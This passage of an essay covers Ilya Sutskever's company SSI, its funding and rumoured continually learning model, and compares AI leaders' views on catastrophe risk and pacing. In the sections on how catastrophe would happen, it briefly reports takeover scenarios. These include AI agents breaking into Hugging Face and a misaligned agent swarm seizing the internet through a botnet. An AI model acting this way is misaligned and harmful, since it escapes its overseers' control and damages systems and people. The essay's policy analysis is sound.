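On 27 July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI and would give it access to enough new Vera Rubin systems to increase SSI's computing power tenfold. The announcement still described SSI as having "one goal and one product". The companies did not disclose the amount, though Verdict cites a Bloomberg report of $5 billion. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* had reported an earlier Nvidia investment in April 2025. SSI had until then relied mainly on Google's chips, according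 to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. The article also quotes Sutskever as saying that the research concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions".

In the Patel interview he said that SSI, which had then raised $3 billion, had enough computing power to prove its ideas because its competitors use much of theirs to serve customers. In July he said, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," which suggests he thinks the ideas have passed their first test. By then SSI had raised more than $7 billion without releasing a notable model or paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

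In August Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model that month. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese news article, links this to a post by Martin Casado, a partner at another of SSI's investors, who said he had access to the most important model of the year but did not name it. According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), unnamed experts believed SSI had built a model whose weights change as it reads. Ordinary models stop learning when training ends and hold new information only temporarily.

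The rumour fits Sutskever's picture of a 15-year-old who learns on the job, but people may have guessed it from that interview. If it is true, the model's safety is harder to test, because a model that keeps learning can change after its developer has finished checking it. Globes reported that Sutskever was silent, and neither he nor SSI seems to have announced a model or denied the reports since.

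### The case against SSI and his replies

The main objection to SSI is that Sutskever is building what he warns about and has published no method for making it safe. According to 机器之心, the company had released no research as of late August 2026, and its website had long offered little beyond a short mission statement and a way to apply for jobs.

When Patel asked what SSI would do differently, Sutskever said he had "some ideas that I think are promising" and wanted to find out whether they were right. He called the company "an attempt to be a voice and a participant". Asked again, he said SSI had a different technical approach, and that all companies would eventually settle on similar alignment strategies. These are modest answers for someone who had promised to keep safety ahead. If every company will reach a similar strategy anyway, SSI's main contribution must be its technical approach,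 which outsiders cannot judge.

Sutskever defended the secrecy only by saying that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". A better defence is that publishing could help less careful companies build dangerous systems. But if the same discovery makes AI both capable and dependable, keeping it secret also withholds the safety benefit from others. The secrecy may not last either. He told Patel that once one company releases a system that learns like a person, the others will know that "something different is possible" and will try to work out how it was done. SSI could therefore build a safe system and still set off a race among companies that copied its capabilities without understanding what made it safe.

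In 2023 he also replied that superintelligence would be very hard to stop because so many groups were trying to build it. That argument is weaker if, as he told Patel, everyone else is doing much the same thing and lacks a crucial idea. If SSI found the idea first, it would bring forward the danger he fears. He could answer that others would find it soon afterwards, since he expects several developers to succeed at about the same time.

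SSI has the advantage of not having to ship products to keep customers. Sutskever also turned down Meta's offer to buy the company, which suggests that he cares about more than a quick payout, although Gross, then SSI's chief executive, left to join Meta. Still, Globes reports estimates that some of SSI's investors are pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product.

SSI could answer much of the objection without revealing its research. It could say what results would make it slow down, and let independent experts check for them. Nvidia has already seen some of the research, but it invests in SSI and supplies its chips, so it has an obvious interest in seeing SSI grow.

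## How his views compare with those of other AI company leaders

Most people who run large AI companies share Sutskever's worry that superintelligence could escape human control. They disagree with him and with one another about how soon that could happen and what to do about it. The table compares him with Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, xAI founder Elon Musk, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. A dash means only that a search found no clear recent answer.

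| | How likely is catastrophe? | How would it come about? | How soon? | What should be done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | No figure found | A powerful system follows its own priorities (2019), or people leave every decision to their AIs (Nov 2025) | 5–20 years to AI that learns like a person and then becomes superhuman (Nov 2025) | Cap the most powerful systems (Nov 2025); develop tools for pacing, but only internationally (July 2026) |
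| Amodei | 25% that things go "really, really badly" (2025) | Loss of control, or misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism (Sept 2026) | Perhaps 1–2 years to AI that builds its successor by itself (Jan 2026) | Slow down without pausing, and pass laws on frontier AI (Sept and Nov 2026) |
| Altman | Large enough to take seriously, no percentage (Oct 2025) | People lose control of the future (Nov 2026), or a few companies hold the power (Apr 2026) | "Close to building digital superintelligence" (2025) | Limit how far superintelligence may exceed people (Nov 2026) |
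| Hassabis | Above zero, no percentage (Feb 2024) | — | — | Set up a US-led international body that could slow the industry (July 2026) |
| Musk | 10–20% that AI "goes bad" (Oct 2024); "not zero" (July 2026) | AI becomes so intelligent that people are no longer in charge (July 2026) | About 5 years to AI that exceeds the sum of human intelligence (July 2026) | Have companies review each other's models (July 2026); slow down (Sept 2026) |
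| Zuckerberg | No figure found | Fear of AI leads to concentrated power (July 2026) | — | Reject centralised control (July 2026) |

### How likely catastrophe is

Sutskever does not appear to have publicly given a probability of extinction or any other AI catastrophe. The *List of p(doom) values* maintained by PauseAI, a campaign group, includes Amodei, Musk and Leike but not him. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations, includes a figure from Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, but only a passage from the Superalignment announcement for Sutskever. Leike gave an estimate of 10–90% a week after he and Sutskever published that announcement. Sutskever may not have agreed with the estimate, but the announcement's wording was broad enough to fit any figure in that range.

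Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, gives his estimate as 10–25% for "a catastrophic outcome". Both descriptions could cover disasters that most people survive, but Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, says the future Amodei was talking about means "our existence".

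Amodei has since rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices can make the risks "very small". His 25% estimate is therefore partly a guess about how people will behave.

Musk's figure has changed meaning as people repeated it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) quotes him telling an investment conference in Riyadh that there was a 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad". In July 2026 Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, described it to him as the chance of "killer robots wiping out humanity". He said only that the risk was "not zero", and when she asked whether 10–20% still held, he talked about the heat death of the universe. He neither repeated nor withdrew the figure in that exchange, although a summary published with the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), describes him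 as standing by it.

Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, would not go further than "not zero" because, she told Fortune, anything more "is just me guessing". Sutskever may be silent on the odds for the same reason, though he does not seem to have said so.

### How it would happen and how soon

Musk's account of the danger is the closest to Sutskever's. Sutskever compared people living with AGI to animals in the way of a highway, and Musk compares them to chimpanzees, which nobody can imagine being in charge of humans. But Musk also told The Economist that the most likely outcome is "incredible abundance for all", and that people probably shouldn't press a stop button even if there were one. He seems willing to accept human disempowerment if people live well. Sutskever treats disempowerment as a problem to solve, which is why he reluctantly suggested that people might become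 part AI.

Amodei describes more specific dangers than Sutskever does, and his worry does not depend on superintelligence. His September 2026 essay starts from the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He thinks an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He expects it would use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also worries about people using AI for bioterrorism, a danger Sutskever has said little about in public.

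Altman's concern about power overlaps with Zuckerberg's. Altman (2026) warns in *Our principles* that a few companies could end up controlling superintelligence. Sutskever's testimony about who will be in charge of AGI suggests that he considers some concentration of power likely.

Musk predicts faster progress than Sutskever. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* reports his prediction that AI may surpass all human intelligence combined within five years, or by about 2031. Sutskever's range for a less advanced level of AI starts at almost the same date and runs to 2045. Altman once wrote that humanity was close to superintelligence, though TechRadar found the language of his April 2026 principles much softer.

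Amodei's pacing essays give no date for superintelligence, but in January 2026 he described a smooth, unyielding rise in AI's abilities and said AI might be a year or two from building its successor by itself. Two months earlier, Sutskever had said that current methods lacked something important.

This disagreement matters for policy. If progress comes mainly from scale and from AI speeding up its own development, regulators can watch the few companies with the largest computers and the best models. But if it depends on a missing idea, a small company could find that idea before regulators were watching it, and Sutskever hopes that company will be SSI.

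### What they want done

Amodei set out three steps in September. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available then. He compares trying to do so to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

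In November he proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided that it needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

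Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei had previously called for 60 days and acknowledged that 14 was much shorter. If, purely for illustration, AI became good enough at research to go through ten generations in a year, 14-day waits would add 140 days in total, while 60-day waits would add 600.

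Sutskever and Amodei both signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but Sutskever wrote that pacing works only if it is international, whereas Amodei is willing to start with one company and then one group of countries. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks starting this way is a serious weakness in Amodei's plan. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States is nowhere near far enough ahead of China to slow down for that long without an international deal. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate, which goes well beyond anything Sutskever has endorsed.

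Amodei could reply that somebody has to go first. He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a good practice and its rivals copy it to attract staff and customers. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Altman did promise to admit independent evaluators within hours of the September essay. The drawback is that a company has more influence when it is ahead, but staying ahead pushes its rivals to move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is encouraging its rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to better safety practices, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate". SSI has the same problem, and it has published no safety practices for its rivals to copy.

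Altman and Brockman's proposal of 30 November resembles the cap on power that Sutskever suggested to Patel a year earlier. However, their limits on superintelligence would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control.

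They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. The measure is simple, but companies also train models to use tools and carry out long tasks, which can make them more dangerous without improving their predictions. Perplexity would be an especially poor guide to the kind of AI Sutskever has in mind, which would learn on the job. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

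On 14 July Hassabis proposed a US-led international body that could slow down the whole industry if necessary, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a Chinese news article. Sutskever, Altman and Brockman proposed a similar international authority in 2023, though they did not ask for American leadership.

The summary of Musk's interview says he endorsed Hassabis's proposal, but the version he described was much weaker. He wanted the leading companies to hold a call every few weeks and review each other's models before release. Fortune reports that he would involve the government only if a company failed to deal with a safety problem that another had flagged. In September he went further and said he agreed with Amodei's call to slow down.

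Zuckerberg is the only one of the six who opposes this approach. In a Wall Street Journal article published the day *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, he wrote that he was puzzled by the talk of doom from people building AI. According to Huxiu, he thinks it is dangerous in itself to believe that AI is safe only if power is extremely concentrated. Meta's own chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the statement and warned that society might not be ready for the rate of progress.

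Zuckerberg's objection is strongest against a body that could decide who may build advanced AI, because whoever controlled that body would have enormous power. It is weaker against embedded evaluators or a waiting period, which would let many companies keep developing AI. Sutskever's warning that a bad implementation could make things worse is compatible with Zuckerberg's concern, but Sutskever still wants these measures.

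### Whether the warnings are self-serving

In 2026, executives who want to slow down faced an accusation that critics had earlier made against the CAIS statement, that warnings of doom are advertising and a distraction. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios reported that some people called this "fear marketing" because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

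Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic had prompted Hubinger's post, denied that such fears were a marketing stunt. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he said executives and senior researchers tone down in the press the fears they express in private. His evidence is second-hand, but he had little reason to promote a company he had just left and was attacking.

The delay is better evidence, because Anthropic gives something up by waiting. Amodei announced it less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, and new shareholders were unlikely to welcome the news that the next model would be late, partly because of alignment. But outsiders cannot easily check how much sooner Anthropic would otherwise have started, and six weeks is short compared with the slowdown Lifland wants. OpenAI likewise says it paused training its most capable models in September "at a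 real competitive cost".

None of this answers Lennard's point about attention, since the pacing proposals would do little about weapons that armies already use.

The other accusation is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Huxiu quotes a commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, who asked whether the American companies wanted to change the rules because they were losing. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had just topped a ranking, and open models, which anyone can download and run, were catching up. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman also said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*, so the statement was not purely an employee initiative. On the other hand, OpenAI had signed a letter supporting open models four days earlier.

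Whether a rule protects the leading companies depends on its design. Audits and embedded evaluators cost a small company proportionately more, unless the law exempts it. A limit on everyone's rate of progress would keep the leaders in front, but a ceiling on capability would let others catch up, since the leaders would reach it first and have to wait. Amodei's plan would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company seeking protection would probably leave out both provisions.

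Some critics doubt that Amodei means it. After Anthropic called in June for a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted to "keep going full speed ahead". Amodei's later rejection of a pause partly supports that view, but the delay and the waiting period count against "full speed". An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, instead criticized Anthropic for understating the risks in its June warning.

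Sutskever has less to gain from advertising than Altman or Amodei because SSI has no product on sale, but he has to keep investors interested. A slowdown could also help SSI by giving it more time to develop its ideas while larger rivals held back, but it could equally hurt the company if the rules took effect just as SSI was ready to use its new Nvidia computers. His comment on *Pacing the Frontier* is unlikely to be salesmanship, because it asks for no exemption and warns that the policy he is supporting could go wrong.
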